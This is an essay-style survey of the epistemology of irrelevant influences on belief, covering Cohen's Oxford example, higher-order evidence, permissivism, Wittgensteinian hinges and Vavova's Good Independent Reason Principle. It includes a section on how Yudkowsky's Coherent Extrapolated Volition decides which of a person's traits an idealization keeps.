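# Irrelevant influences on belief and value: which differences in starting point an ideal reasoner should discount

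## How the place we start from shapes what we believe and value

Upbringing, culture, temperament and chance shape many of people's convictions but have no bearing on whether those convictions are true. Philosophers call such factors irrelevant influences. Epistemologists, who study knowledge and justified belief, disagree about whether a person who discovers such an influence on a belief should become less confident in it. Some proposals in ethics and in the design of artificial intelligence appeal to what people would want after ideal reflection. Anyone who spells out such a proposal faces the related question of which influences the reflection removes and which it keeps as part of the person.

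A reasoner's starting point is everything she brings to reflection, including her prior beliefs, her standards for weighing evidence, her values, her temperament, and even the order in which she encountered the arguments. She discounts an influence when she corrects a belief or value so that it no longer depends on that influence.

### Cohen at Oxford

Most of the recent discussion goes back to an autobiographical case. In 1961 the political philosopher G. A. Cohen could do his graduate work at Harvard or Oxford. He recalls in *Paradoxes of Conviction* (2000) that he chose Oxford because leaving Montreal for Europe seemed more exciting than leaving it for Massachusetts. Oxford philosophers of the time put great weight on the distinction between analytic truths, which are true purely because of what their words mean ("all bachelors are unmarried"), and synthetic truths, which depend on something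 more. At Harvard, W. V. O. Quine denied that there were any analytic truths. Cohen read Quine's attack in his second year. He did not want it to succeed, but he worked hard to understand it, using articles from both sides, and decided that the arguments were bad.

He was disturbed that philosophers of his generation who had studied at Harvard mostly rejected the distinction, while those who had studied at Oxford mostly accepted it. He could not believe that each group had reached its view by independent reasoning. In some sense, then, he believed in the distinction because he had gone to Oxford, and that is no reason to think the distinction is sound.

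Cohen gives no figures for this pattern and relies on his acquaintance with his own generation. Self-selection could explain part of it, since some students may have gone to Harvard because they already liked Quine's views. But it cannot explain Cohen's own case, because he chose Oxford for a frivolous reason. He knew little of Oxford philosophy before he arrived and had no opinion on whether Quine was a better philosopher than A. J. Ayer, Quine's counterpart there.

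In his other, invented case, identical twins grow up apart, one as a devout Presbyterian and the other as a devout Roman Catholic. They meet at twenty and argue, but each has heard the other's arguments before and has learned how to answer them. Each then realizes that, if raised in the other's home, they would very probably have held the other's faith. Cohen thinks this ought to make it harder for both to go on believing as they did. He adds that a plausible story about a hypothetical twin should be just as troubling as meeting a real one. Cohen himself grew up in a communist household in Montreal, and he admits that a long-lost twin with a relaxed attitude to inequality would shake his egalitarianism even if the twin brought no new argument.

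When Cohen says that the sisters believe different things because of their upbringing, he means that upbringing explains the difference, and that the quality of their evidence and thinking does not. Each sister may still have grounds for her belief, and Cohen has in mind beliefs that have survived reflection. A person who grew up believing that the earth is round can admit without worry that a flat-earth childhood would have given him the opposite belief, because he can point to overwhelming grounds for his own. But the Catholic, if she is candid, concedes that the Presbyterian's grounds are no worse than hers.

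From this Cohen builds an argument with three premises:

1. It is irrational to believe one thing rather than a rival when you know that you have no good reason to prefer it.
2. You have no good reason to prefer it if you cannot justifiably think your grounds better than those other people have for the rival.
3. In many cases of inherited belief, people can come to see that upbringing, and no advantage in their grounds, explains why they hold the one view and not the other.

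It follows that many beliefs of thoughtful people are irrational, which hardly anyone accepts. Cohen said he was not sure the argument was sound, but he could not easily find a fault in it. One reply he considered is that each community knows the deeper case for its own view, so an Oxford graduate has better grounds for the distinction than a visitor from Harvard would suppose. This helps explain how intelligent people disagree, but it does not help the Oxford graduate decide what to believe, since he can be fairly sure that he could have learned an equally deep case against the distinction at Harvard.

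The second premise seems to me the natural one to challenge, and philosophers who hold that one body of evidence can allow more than one rational response do challenge it. The third premise can be challenged too, though this is easy to overlook. It requires the believer to concede that the two sets of grounds are equally good, and she may have reasons to refuse.

### What makes an influence irrelevant

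Cohen gave examples of irrelevant influences but did not define the term. Vavova's *Irrelevant Influences* (2016) defines an influence as irrelevant to my belief that p if it (a) has influenced that belief and (b) does not bear on the truth of p.

Under this definition, a factor is irrelevant only relative to a particular person and belief. Being born in San Francisco may have shaped Elise's beliefs about gay rights, but it has no bearing on whether those beliefs are true. The same fact is directly relevant to a friend's belief about where Elise was born. So no type of factor, whether genetic, social or historical, is irrelevant to every belief.

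Vavova also leaves open how the influence works. In some cases a factor causes the belief. In others the worry is counterfactual, that I would have believed otherwise without the factor. Sometimes that counterfactual makes no sense, as when the factor is the evolutionary history of the species, because I would not have existed without it. The influence also doesn't have to push people towards their parents' views, since a staunch atheist may owe her atheism to a very religious home.

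Much confusion in everyday argument comes from running together two questions: which influences are irrelevant, and which of those are a problem, in the sense that learning of them should change how confident a person is. Vavova's definition deliberately answers only the first. If she had defined irrelevant influences as harmful ones, she would have begged the question against everyone who thinks that a belief with an accidental origin can be perfectly reasonable. "You only believe that because you grew up in a liberal family" may correctly identify an irrelevant influence without settling whether the person should change their confidence in the belief.

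### Evidence about one's own thinking

A fact that has no bearing on p could still give someone a reason to doubt p. The usual explanation is that the fact is higher-order evidence, which is evidence about how well a person has judged the evidence, not about the subject itself. Christensen (2010), in *Higher Order Evidence*, gives the examples of learning that one is tired, that one has taken a drug, or that other competent and well-informed people disagree.

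The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* describes a standard case. Aisha is flying a small unpressurized plane and wants to know whether she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii. Her gauges and maps support the conclusion that she does to a degree of 0.99, and she reasons correctly from them to that conclusion. Then she checks her altitude and sees that she is at serious risk of hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen that impairs reasoning while leaving the person feeling clear-headed. She knows that pilots who do this kind of calculation at this height get it right only half the time. Her altitude is not evidence about whether she has enough fuel, yet it seems reckless for her to fly on as confident as before.

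In an ordinary correction, such as learning that a red lamp is shining on a wall that looks red, you stop trusting the colour but can still see that you responded sensibly to how the wall looked. Aisha, however, comes to doubt whether her instruments ever supported her conclusion, and whether she read them properly. A colleague on the ground who reads the same dials has no reason to share her doubt, much as a Harvard philosopher learns nothing about her own reliability from hearing where Cohen studied.

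Epistemologists disagree about what Aisha should do. Many say that she should become much less confident about the fuel. Others reply that her readings still support the conclusion as strongly as they ever did, and that news about her brain cannot change this. Christensen accepts a drawback of the first view, which is that the most rational response to such evidence may violate some ideal of good reasoning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists upbringing among the proposed sources of higher-order evidence, but the analogy with hypoxia is loose in an important respect, because Aisha has a known error rate, while the Presbyterian twin knows only that her sister came to believe otherwise.

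In his 2010 paper "You Just Believe That Because…", Roger White also distinguishes between causes that *block* justification and causes that *undermine* it. If a cause blocks justification, the person was never justified in holding the belief, whether or not she ever finds out how it arose. If a cause undermines justification, she was justified until she learned about it. A belief that a hypnotist implants, with no evidence behind it, is a plausible case of blocking. Aisha's is a case of undermining, since she had reasoned correctly and was justified until she looked at the altimeter. If Oxford made Cohen's belief unjustified, it could have done so in either way. Perhaps charm and friendship persuaded him instead of arguments, and he was never justified. Or perhaps he judged the arguments well and was justified until he noticed the pattern.

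### Idealization

The distinction matters more for a person who knows everything. An idealization is a description of what someone would believe or want under improved conditions, such as full information and longer reflection. Some philosophers define what is good for a person, or even what is valuable at all, in terms of what she would want under such conditions. A person with full information would know the history of all her convictions, including every cause that can undermine a conviction once it is known. If accidental origins undermine convictions in general, she may have very few left to reflect with.

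Cohen noticed that the past troubles us less when it shapes feelings than when it shapes beliefs, because nobody expects feelings to rest on evidence. The political theorist Brian Barry gave him an example that lies somewhere between the two. Two people see the same play, agree on its merits and faults, and differ over how much each merit counts. Barry saw nothing irrational in that. Cohen answered that it depends on what the two think explains the difference. They can comfortably go on disagreeing if each believes that he has the better judgement, but Cohen thought the suspicion of irrationality returned if both attribute the difference to background alone. I am much less sure than he was that it returns when only the weights differ and no fact is in dispute.

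One well-known idealization consists almost entirely of such weights. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) asked what a superintelligent machine should do if its builders could give it any goal they liked. His answer, usually called CEV, was that the machine should act on what humankind would want after four improvements. He explains two of them through an imaginary man named Fred.

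Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. If he knew more, he would ask for box B, and in the sense that matters, he already wants box B.

The clause "thought faster" covers thinking better as well as thinking for longer. For example, someone might plan to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks, but after another week's thought he would see a simpler way and prefer it.

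Yudkowsky asks what we would want if we "were more the people we wished we were." In his example, Fred decides to kill Steve because he hates him, but rationalizes the decision by saying that Steve is a danger to others. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. If he hated less, he would be horrified at the plan, so Yudkowsky leaves the killing out of Fred's volition.

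The phrase *had grown up farther together* means that the procedure should model how people develop in one another's company, rather than what each would become alone.

Four more clauses govern what the machine does with the results. It acts where the extrapolation *converges*, and leaves options open where people's future choices are unpredictable. It acts where wishes *cohere*, which depends on their strength and clarity as well as how many people share them, so a firm preference in 10 per cent of humanity might outweigh a weak and muddled one in 60 per cent. It extrapolates *as we wish that extrapolated*, counting only the desires and traits that a person would want counted. And it interprets the outcome *as we wish that interpreted*, which allows the procedure to rewrite or replace itself.

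Yudkowsky called this wording poetic and expected to revise it. A later restatement, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, reduces the improvements in a single person to three: knowing more, considering more arguments, and knowing oneself better, with some added self-control. It concedes that even phrases like "know more" and "extrapolate a human" seem to build in values.

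In Yudkowsky's example of Fred and Steve, Fred's hatred and his belief about hatred were both shaped by his past. Yudkowsky reduces the hatred and keeps the belief. We could instead weaken the belief, which Fred may have picked up from his elders, and keep the hatred. Fred would then look back on his old scruples with contempt. No fact about the world that Fred was missing settles which change to make. Most of us prefer the first, and have good moral reasons to, but the choice then depends partly on our own preference.

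The procedure also can't avoid the choice by keeping everything about Fred or keeping nothing. If it keeps him exactly as he is, he gets box A, and if it keeps nothing, there is no Fred left whose wishes it could extrapolate. Even the clause about knowing more requires Fred to have some way of weighing what he learns, and new arguments have to reach him in some order. The clause about extrapolating as we wish leaves the choice to Fred, but his wishes about which of his traits should count come from the same upbringing as the traits.

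Yudkowsky expected that different possible future versions of Fred, each with years more education, would probably design different machines. He also wrote that the programmers choose the starting point, and that different reasonable definitions of volition might lead to different stable results or to much the same one, though he did not claim to know which.

### Ana and Bea

Ana and Bea are hypothetical non-identical twins who grew up in different homes. They are equally intelligent and careful. Ana supports a bill before their parliament to lengthen prison sentences for burglary, and Bea opposes it. Four differences between them explain the disagreement.

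- **The statistic.** A teacher told Ana that longer sentences had halved burglary in a neighbouring country. The figure was false, and neither Ana nor the teacher knew it. Bea never heard it.
- **Loyalty to kin.** Ana's household prized loyalty to relatives, so she thinks first of her own family's safety. Bea's taught her to give strangers the same weight, prisoners included.
- **Caution.** Ana has a cautious temperament and would accept the certain cost of more prisons to avoid a possible rise in crime. Bea would take the chance.
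- **Order.** Ana heard the argument for the bill before the argument against it. Bea heard the same two arguments the other way round, and each twin was more taken with the one she heard first.

If any of the four differences moved Ana towards believing the factual claim that longer sentences reduce burglary, that difference meets both of Vavova's conditions: it influenced her, and it has no bearing on how sentences affect burglary rates. This includes the statistic, which looked like evidence but was a false figure about another country. Ana's household plainly influenced her conviction that her family's safety should come first. Whether the second condition applies to this value depends on whether there is a truth about how much people owe their relatives, because otherwise there is nothing for her household to be irrelevant to. Philosophers disagree about whether there is such a truth,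 and many think there isn't.

Suppose the twins meet and learn of all four differences. Ana will drop the statistic once she finds out it is false. But she may still support the bill, because she is as cautious as before, loves her family just as much, and may still think the argument she heard first is better.

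## The view that an accidental origin is no reason to revise

Ana might answer that only the false statistic gives her a reason to change her mind, and that the other influences are just facts about her life. Several philosophers have defended similar answers, though on very different grounds.

### Dworkin's appeal to luck

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin gave the simplest defence in a 1996 article, *Objectivity and Truth: You'd Better Believe It*. Vavova presents it as a dilemma. If Cohen has no good reasons to accept the analytic/synthetic distinction, he should give it up, wherever he studied. If he does have good reasons, noticing the pattern at Harvard doesn't weaken them. He can keep his belief and, in Dworkin's phrase, "count it as a piece of luck" that his background inclined him towards what his evidence supports.

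Much can be said for this view. A woman who had an excellent chemistry teacher by chance owes many true beliefs about acids to that accident, and nobody thinks she should hold them less firmly. A general rule of discounting beliefs because of their accidental origins would also bring back Cohen's unwelcome conclusion that many beliefs of thoughtful people are irrational. And a fact about a believer's life seems to be the wrong sort of thing to weigh against an argument about meaning, God, or prisons.

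Vavova objects that if only evidence about the subject counts, people may ignore any evidence about their own thinking, however damning. Suppose a woman learns that a hypnotist made her believe that Portland is the capital of Maine. A student discovers that his favourite biology textbook is badly out of date. A layman who thinks the average Barosaurus was small and lithe hears that the world's palaeontologists think it was big and heavy. None of them has learned anything directly about state capitals, biology or dinosaurs, yet all three should become less confident, even if one of them happens to be right. Dworkin accepted these consequences. Thomas Kelly defended a similar view about disagreement in 2005 but had backed away from it by 2010.

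The cases refute the general rule and show where the dilemma goes wrong. Cohen's reasons are either good or bad, but he doesn't know for certain which, and learning how he came to find them convincing may give him evidence about that. The hypnotized woman could congratulate herself on her luck as sincerely as Cohen could. The chemistry pupil is in a better position because she can point to laboratories and to other schools that teach the same things. Cohen has no comparable check on Oxford's influence, but it doesn't follow that this influence was like hypnosis.

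### Whether origins add anything to disagreement

White (2010) grants that Cohen may have reason to worry, but denies that the reason is the origin of his belief. He compares two cases. In Correlation, equally able philosophers who know the same arguments are divided over the distinction, and the division follows their graduate schools. In No Correlation, they are divided just as evenly, but each school has graduates on both sides. In both cases, a philosopher who accepts the distinction knows that many equally able people have considered the same arguments and rejected it. If this troubles him as much in No Correlation as in Correlation, then the fact that Cohen acquired his belief at Oxford seems to give him no further reason to worry.

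To test the influence without the disagreement, White considers a variant in which Harvard has no graduate students, but Cohen has good reason to believe that any it had would reject the distinction. White grants that this undermines Cohen's belief and considers two explanations. Cohen may know that professors sway their students by less than rational means, or that clever, articulate philosophers can make a compelling case for a false view. On either explanation, the imaginary students matter because intelligent people educated at Harvard would disagree with Cohen, so White concludes that this is the problem of disagreement again.

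We can imagine an intelligent opponent for any belief, so if imaginary opponents count, no belief is safe. Vavova reports that Andreas Mogensen, who defends White's position under the name of the Disagreement Hypothesis, answers this problem by distinguishing merely possible disagreement from disagreement that is "arbitrarily absent". Suppose Harvard has no graduate students because a fire destroyed their building. The fire has no bearing on whether there are analytic truths, so the absence of Harvard students who would disagree with Cohen should not reassure him. By contrast, the evidence explains why so few well-informed people think the earth is flat, so that lack of disagreement is not arbitrary.

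Vavova accepts that arbitrarily absent disagreement can be evidence of error, but she denies that this makes disagreement the source of the trouble. Even if some possible disagreement accompanies every irrelevant influence, that correlation doesn't show which of the two is the problem. People can learn of a bad influence without learning of anyone who disagrees with them, as when they read in a psychology journal about a bias that everyone shares, or discover that a dictator has brainwashed the whole population. If the influence is evolution, there may be no alternative version of us to disagree with, since evolution might have produced nothing more complex than slugs. Disagreement can also occur without an irrelevant influence, as when two people get different answers to a sum because of a simple slip. She concludes that disagreement and irrelevant influence are two kinds of evidence of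 error, and that either can alert a person to the other.

White could say that the dictator's subjects face arbitrarily absent disagreement, since some of them would have dissented without the brainwashing. The natural explanation of why this missing dissent should matter to them is that brainwashing is an unreliable way to form beliefs. But then their reason to revise is the unreliability rather than the missing dissent.

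Correlation and No Correlation are also less alike than they look. In No Correlation, a philosopher can still suppose that one camp has better judgement and that he belongs to it. In Correlation, this is harder to believe unless he thinks that Oxford trains better judges. The origin of an opinion can also reduce the worry. If every Harvard graduate simply absorbed Quine's opinion from Quine, a hundred of them add little to the one opinion Cohen already knew about. The same amount of disagreement can therefore deserve more or less weight depending on where the opinions came from, so origins do add something.

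### When the evidence allows more than one answer

A third defence allows that evidence about one's own thinking can matter, and depends on what such evidence would have to show. Schoenfield (2014) wrote *Permission to Believe* partly on behalf of two religious friends. One of them told her that the only challenge to his faith that had ever really concerned him was that the community he grew up in had caused it.

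Schoenfield's argument depends on rejecting Uniqueness, the principle that for any body of evidence and any proposition, a person with that evidence can rationally take exactly one attitude to the proposition. The attitude might be belief, suspension of judgement or some precise degree of confidence. Permissivism is the view that Uniqueness is false. She defends a strong version of permissivism, on which the same evidence sometimes makes it rational to believe a proposition and equally rational to believe that it is false. She calls these permissive cases.

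Palaeontologists disagree about what killed the dinosaurs, and it seems wrong to say that everyone who is mistaken must be irrational. Alvin Goldman pointed out that people seldom have exactly the same evidence, which may explain why the experts disagree. Schoenfield thinks this explains some disagreements but not all, because palaeontologists get their relevant evidence from books and papers that they can all read. If everything else they knew also counted, even the layout of grocery stores in Ohio, we could no longer say that a palaeontologist has more relevant evidence than a philosopher who has shopped more in Ohio. She also asks how many black ravens a person must see before it is rational to believe that all ravens are black. A defender of Uniqueness has to hold that there is an exact number, say 28, and it is hard to see what could determine it.

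The raven case suggests only that the boundary of rational belief is imprecise, so that one careful person may believe a little sooner than another. She needs the much stronger claim that two people can hold opposite beliefs on the same evidence and both be rational. The dinosaur case comes closer to supporting that claim, but it rests on an intuition that defenders of Uniqueness will not share.

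Schoenfield explains disagreement between rational people with the same evidence by differences in their epistemic standards, or ways of weighing evidence. She treats a set of standards as a function from bodies of evidence to states of belief. A person who holds a set of standards is confident that forming opinions by them will give her high confidence in truths and low confidence in falsehoods. For a Bayesian, who represents beliefs as probabilities, the standards include her priors, and it is a further question whether priors produced by chance need correcting. One scientist might value simplicity above explanatory power while another ranks them the other way round. If both rankings are rational, the two may rationally accept different theories, though no single set of standards supports both a proposition and its denial.

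Her main argument has three premises:

1. Permissivism is true.
2. If permissivism is true, there is no good motivation for saying that people in permissive cases should become much less confident when they learn of an irrelevant influence.
3. If there is no good motivation for saying this, they need not become much less confident.

She says little about the third, because she thinks someone who formed a belief rationally may keep it until she meets a reason to give it up. Most of her argument concerns the second, and it begins with a case where an influence clearly is troubling. In it, you solve a logic problem and conclude that p, then learn that your teacher tossed a coin and, if it landed tails, put a drug in your coffee that makes nearly everyone get such problems wrong. Schoenfield assumes that you, like Aisha in her plane, should now be less confident.

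Two principles could explain why:

- **Rational Independence.** Suppose that, apart from your reasoning about p, you reasonably think there is a significant chance that a belief in p reached in your circumstances would be *irrational*. Then, if you reason your way to p, you should become much less confident of it.
- **Truth Independence.** Suppose that, apart from your reasoning about p, you reasonably think there is a significant chance that a belief in p reached in your circumstances would be *false*. Then, if you reason your way to p, you should become much less confident of it.

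Without the words "apart from your reasoning", you could dismiss the worry too easily by arguing that p is the right answer, that you reached it, and that you therefore never drank the drug.

The two principles give the same verdict in the logic problem but different verdicts in a case Schoenfield calls Community. You grew up among religious people and believe in God after long thought about the arguments. You then learn that, if you had grown up elsewhere, you would have rejected those arguments on the same evidence and become an atheist. Schoenfield assumes without argument that this is a permissive case, so either community would have given you rational standards and a rational belief. Rational Independence then gives you no reason to worry, but Truth Independence does, because once you set aside your reasoning about religion, you have no view on whether God exists and so no reason to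 expect that your community led you to the truth.

Someone who thinks the religious believer should lose confidence therefore needs Truth Independence. Schoenfield rejects that principle because of the example of Caveman, a perfectly rational man who reasons his way to belief in God alone in a cave, where no community or drug can influence him. He recognizes that someone could rationally reach the opposite conclusion from the same evidence. If he sets his reasoning aside, he is neutral about whether God exists. If being neutral means giving the two answers equal odds, he should have expected whichever answer he reached to have a one-half probability of being true. Under Truth Independence he must then give up his belief, although no irrelevant influence has affected it. The principle would forbid belief in every permissive case, which amounts to saying that there are none. A permissivist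 therefore has to reject it, and under Rational Independence the believer can keep her faith.

If this works, it removes the second premise of Cohen's argument. The Presbyterian twin can admit that her sister's grounds are just as rational as her own and still think her own belief is more likely to be true, because she judges by her own standards. It also limits what White could gain by reducing origins to disagreement. Two friends who split a restaurant bill and get different answers should both lose confidence, because arithmetic allows only one answer and at least one of them has made a mistake. On Schoenfield's view, two friends who disagree about God in a permissive case need not lose confidence, since neither has grounds to suspect a failure of reason. But this defense requires believers to regard the people they disagree with as equally rational, which many would refuse to do.

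The Caveman example also supports an objection to her view. Someone who finds Truth Independence compelling may conclude that people can't rationally hold a belief while knowing that its denial is just as rational on their evidence. People want their beliefs to be true as well as rational, and before Caveman begins, his conclusion is no more likely to be right than a coin toss. How people respond depends on whether they are more confident in Truth Independence or in examples like the palaeontologists.

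### The charge of arbitrariness

White had already raised a related objection. If believing p and believing its denial are equally rational, there seems to be no point in studying the evidence. A permissivist could choose at random between two pills, each of which produces one of the beliefs, and end up with a belief that is just as rational.

Schoenfield answers that the person has reason to refuse the pill either way, though the reason depends on how the pill works. A pill that changes only her belief may leave her with an opinion that conflicts with her own standards, which she takes to be her best guide to truth. A pill that also changes her standards would avoid this conflict, but she does not now think that the new standards would serve her as well as her present ones.

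White can ask what reason a permissivist has to trust her own standards over others she considers equally rational. Schoenfield says that any reason she could give would already rely on those standards, and that a defender of Uniqueness is no better off, because he can't show that his standards are the only rational ones without using them either. This is a fair reply, but she concedes in a footnote that the two positions are not quite equal. The defender of Uniqueness can reason that his standards have proved rational on many other questions, that some general capacity explains this, and that the same capacity has probably served him well here. A permissivist can't appeal to such a capacity. On her view, the people who end up with the more accurate standards are "just lucky", as Schoenfield writes, because being rational does not explain why they have those standards rather than other rational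 ones.

So luck matters again, though it now applies to a person's standards, where Dworkin applied it to the belief. White describes a case that makes it hard to say whether a person is entitled to think she is one of the lucky ones. An applicant has no opinion about the analytic/synthetic distinction. He knows that, on the same evidence, Oxford would lead him rationally to accept it and Harvard would lead him rationally to reject it. He then learns by letter that Oxford has admitted him and Harvard has turned him down. Under Bas van Fraassen's principle of Reflection, someone who knows what she will rationally believe later, without having lost any information, should believe it now. The applicant would then have to accept the distinction as soon as he read the letter, which is absurd.

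Schoenfield restricts the principle to future selves who share one's present standards. An atheist need not defer to a priest about miracles just because the priest knows more about the Bible. Likewise, the applicant need not defer to the Oxford graduate he will become, so he stays agnostic while he reads his letter. Once he has his degree, however, he may trust standards he previously had no reason to trust, although the same arguments would have convinced him of the opposite in Massachusetts. Schoenfield acknowledges this tension, saying that one shouldn't take the pill but shouldn't worry on finding that one has taken it.

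Robert Mark Simpson argued in *Permissivism and the Arbitrariness Objection* (2017) that Schoenfield's appeal to standards does not remove the arbitrariness. He thought an appeal to standards could remove it by taking account of differences in people's cognitive abilities, because a person has a reason to use the standards that suit their own abilities. This supplies the sort of reason that Schoenfield's permissivist lacked, but it does not help everyone whose beliefs have accidental origins. Cohen's identical twins presumably began with much the same abilities, so a difference in ability can't justify their different faiths unless their two homes developed different abilities in them. And a young man's wish to see Europe is no evidence that Oxford's way of weighing arguments suited his mind better than Harvard's.

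### Influences that make people break their own standards

Schoenfield is less sure that her argument protects Cohen's belief. He was an adult when he arrived at Oxford, and the standards of reasoning he already had may have determined what he ought to think about the distinction. If Oxford led him to a different view, his belief was irrational by his own standards, and Rational Independence gives him a reason to doubt it. She thinks beliefs formed early in life are safer because they helped to shape the person's other beliefs and so are less likely to conflict with them. On this account, the religious twins have less reason to doubt their beliefs than Cohen has to doubt his.

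Schoenfield's distinction has an uncomfortable consequence. People whose beliefs were all shaped by a sect from infancy would have less reason to revise them on learning of their origin than people who joined a sect as students. Yet a belief's fit with a person's other beliefs is only weak support for it when they all came from the same upbringing. Schoenfield can reply that the sect may have instilled irrational standards, since she does not think that every set of standards is permissible. But a member would have to use those same standards to judge whether they are rational.

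Vavova takes the concession further, arguing that a person whose standards demand consistency may still hold inconsistent beliefs because of bias, a poor memory or wishful thinking, and that learning about an influence can alert her to this. Only an extreme permissivism, on which anything is rational, would rule out such errors. Permissivism therefore reduces but does not eliminate the mistakes that learning about an irrelevant influence can reveal, and most permissivists could accept Vavova's proposal, the Good Independent Reason Principle.

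Neither Ana nor Bea would claim that an argument is stronger because it was heard first. If the order in which they heard the arguments moved them, it made them break standards they both hold, and permissivism doesn't defend that. Ana's caution is harder to classify. Insofar as it affects how much evidence she wants before she believes that longer sentences work, it could be part of her standards, and Schoenfield would then let her keep it. The argument doesn't apply to the false statistic, because only one twin had heard it, so their evidence differed.

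### Inherited convictions as hinges

Belief in God is Schoenfield's main example of a conviction that can survive the discovery of its origin. Coliva (2025), in *Deep disagreements and the genealogical challenge*, uses the same example and reaches the opposite conclusion. She draws on *On Certainty*, Ludwig Wittgenstein's notes from 1949 to 1951. Wittgenstein compared certain convictions to the hinges of a door, which must stay in place for the door to turn. People need to hold some things fixed before they can question anything else, and they rarely acquire these convictions by checking them. A child who hears that someone climbed a mountain many years ago doesn't ask whether the mountain existed then, but accepts that it did as part of the story.

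Evidence for a hinge tends to presuppose it. Fossils support the great age of the earth only for someone who already assumes that the earth did not begin a few minutes ago with the fossils inside it. Hinges are therefore very good examples of beliefs people hold just because of how they grew up. Coliva argues that some of them are still rational to hold, and she sorts them into three groups.

Coliva uses the term *de jure* hinges for the assumptions that make it possible to have reasons at all, such as "There are physical objects". Someone who looks in a drawer for the paper she put there yesterday assumes that things go on existing when nobody perceives them. Without that assumption, she could learn nothing about the paper from her experience. Coliva counts the assumption as rational, although no independent evidence supports it, because she thinks rationality extends to whatever makes justification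 possible.

*De facto* hinges are more local, and evidence can overturn them. Her example is "No one has ever been on the Moon", which was rational to believe before 1969. Wittgenstein took it for granted because of when he lived, but there was nothing wrong with his reasons, and he would presumably have changed his mind if he had lived to see the landing.

"God exists" is one of the *nurtured* hinges, which people typically acquire with a culture and which often mark them as members of it. Coliva holds that a believer no longer holds such a conviction rationally once she realizes that her reasons beg the question or are no stronger than those on the other side. The believer cites the Bible, but it counts as the word of God only to someone who already believes in God. The atheist appeals to scientific causes alone, and the believer replies that a divine purpose may lie behind them. More evidence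 of either sort would not settle the matter. Agnosticism is the default position on an unproved theorem because everyone knows what a proof would look like, but Coliva does not think it is the default on God's existence.

Disagreements of this kind, in which neither party has a reason that the other must accept, are called deep disagreements. Coliva thinks the accusation "you just believe that because of your upbringing" has force only where it exposes a deep disagreement. Like White, she thinks the problem of origins derives from disagreement, but she does not think ordinary disagreement is enough. She reads Mogensen as holding that it is enough for the matter to be important, and she rejects this too. For example, siblings may care a great deal whether one of them is due $100,000 or $200,000 of an inheritance, but they can presumably find out without begging the question.

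Coliva and Schoenfield agree that the theist has no neutral proof to offer. Schoenfield thinks everyone who reasons is ordinarily in this position, and that it gives nobody a special reason to doubt. Coliva thinks a belief without such a proof loses its rational standing, unless it is one that reasoning can't do without. Her exception is a reasonable account of what people may take for granted. It doesn't make the exempted convictions more likely to be true, and on her reading Wittgenstein never thought it did.

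Coliva tentatively extends the scheme to morality. She suggests that "Inflicting unmotivated pain is wrong" is rationally held because someone who doubted it would hardly be engaged in moral reasoning. "Slavery is wrong" resembles the *de facto* hinges. People once denied it, but so many good reasons now support it that the investigation is closed. "Eating meat is wrong" is more like "God exists", since vegetarians and meat-eaters each find the other side's reasons weak or question-begging.

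The verdict on slavery is surely correct, but her test may not yield it. A Roman slaveholder could have said that the arguments for abolition begged the question against him, much as a meat-eater today says of the arguments for vegetarianism. To treat the two cases differently, we have to judge that the reasons against slavery are good and that the slaveholder was wrong to dismiss them. We, like him, learned to judge such reasons from our upbringing.

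## The view that only independent evidence of error calls for revision

If people can judge reasons only by standards that their upbringing gave them, they can't check all of those standards at once. Vavova thinks they don't have to, because a person should revise a belief only when she has a reason to think she went wrong in forming it that doesn't depend on the belief or on the arguments for it. Otherwise she may keep the belief, even if its origin was accidental.

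### The primed subject and the experimenter

Vavova starts from an imaginary experiment that she calls Primed. A woman watches a video and then reads data on whether pets ease the suffering of chronically ill elderly patients, a subject she knows nothing about. She finds the data overwhelmingly convincing and buys her grandmother a puppy. Later, the experimenters email her to say that the video shown to half the subjects contained subliminal images meant to push them towards one reading of the data. All of those subjects came to believe what the images suggested and found the data compelling. The experimenters can't tell her which group she was in.

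The subject can't dismiss the email by reasoning that pet therapy works and she believes it works, so she must have been lucky enough to see the ordinary video. Yet the experimenter can reasonably say "How lucky that I wasn't primed!" Both women know that priming distorts judgement and that it could have happened to them. But the experimenter knows this only as a bare possibility, like the possibility that she was adopted, whereas the subject has learned that the chance is one in two. Vavova draws the same contrast with two conversations. In one, a friend remarks that you might both be brains in vats. In the other, she confesses that she tossed a coin yesterday to decide whether to put your brain in a vat, which, unlike the remark, makes the error probable.

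Vavova gives just the even chance of priming, but some assumed figures show how much it matters. Suppose that unprimed subjects judge data of this kind correctly 90 per cent of the time, and primed subjects 50 per cent of the time. Before the email, the woman could reasonably be 90 per cent confident. Afterwards her confidence should be

0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.70

If an experimenter thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that a colleague has primed her, her confidence would fall from 0.90 to 0.62. With a 30 per cent chance it would fall only to 0.78, and with a chance of one in a thousand it can stay at almost exactly 0.90.

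The direction of the influence matters too. Suppose the woman also learns that the images favoured pet therapy, and that before seeing the data she thought it as likely to work as not. Out of 100 subjects, she should expect all 50 primed ones and about 25 of the others to conclude that it works. Two thirds of the people who share her conclusion would be primed, so her confidence should fall further, to about 0.63. If the images had favoured the opposite conclusion, she could go back to 0.90, because every primed subject believed what the images suggested and she did not. This is why Vavova gives no general formula for how far, or even in which direction, a person should revise.

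### Two principles

Vavova generalizes from the case to a principle of her own and contrasts it with a stricter one, which White took to lie behind worries like Cohen's:

- **Good Independent Reason Principle (GIRP).** To the extent that you have a good independent reason to think you are mistaken about p, revise your confidence in p accordingly, as far as you can.
- **No Independent Reason Principle (NIRP).** To the extent that you lack a good independent reason to think you are *not* mistaken about matters like p, revise your confidence in p accordingly, as far as you can.

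She uses "mistaken" to cover irrationality, overconfidence, unreliability and incoherence as well as false belief. Both principles include an independence requirement, under which people must judge their own reliability without relying on the belief in question or the reasoning behind it. If a person has no independent information either way, GIRP lets them stay as confident as before, but NIRP requires them to become less confident.

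NIRP leads to general scepticism. Someone who wonders whether her eyesight is reliable can check it by touch, or by asking other people what they see. But NIRP applies to her touch and hearing as well, and once she has called all her senses into question, she has no observations left to check any of them against. The possibility that she is a brain in a vat calls them all into question at once, since everything she could cite against it would seem the same to her if it were true. White concluded that people must sometimes be allowed to endorse their own reasoning from within. Vavova replies that White considered only principles like NIRP. If people have to revise only when they have a reason to think they are unreliable, the mere possibility of a vat doesn't require them to revise, and the woman in Primed still can't conclude that she was lucky.

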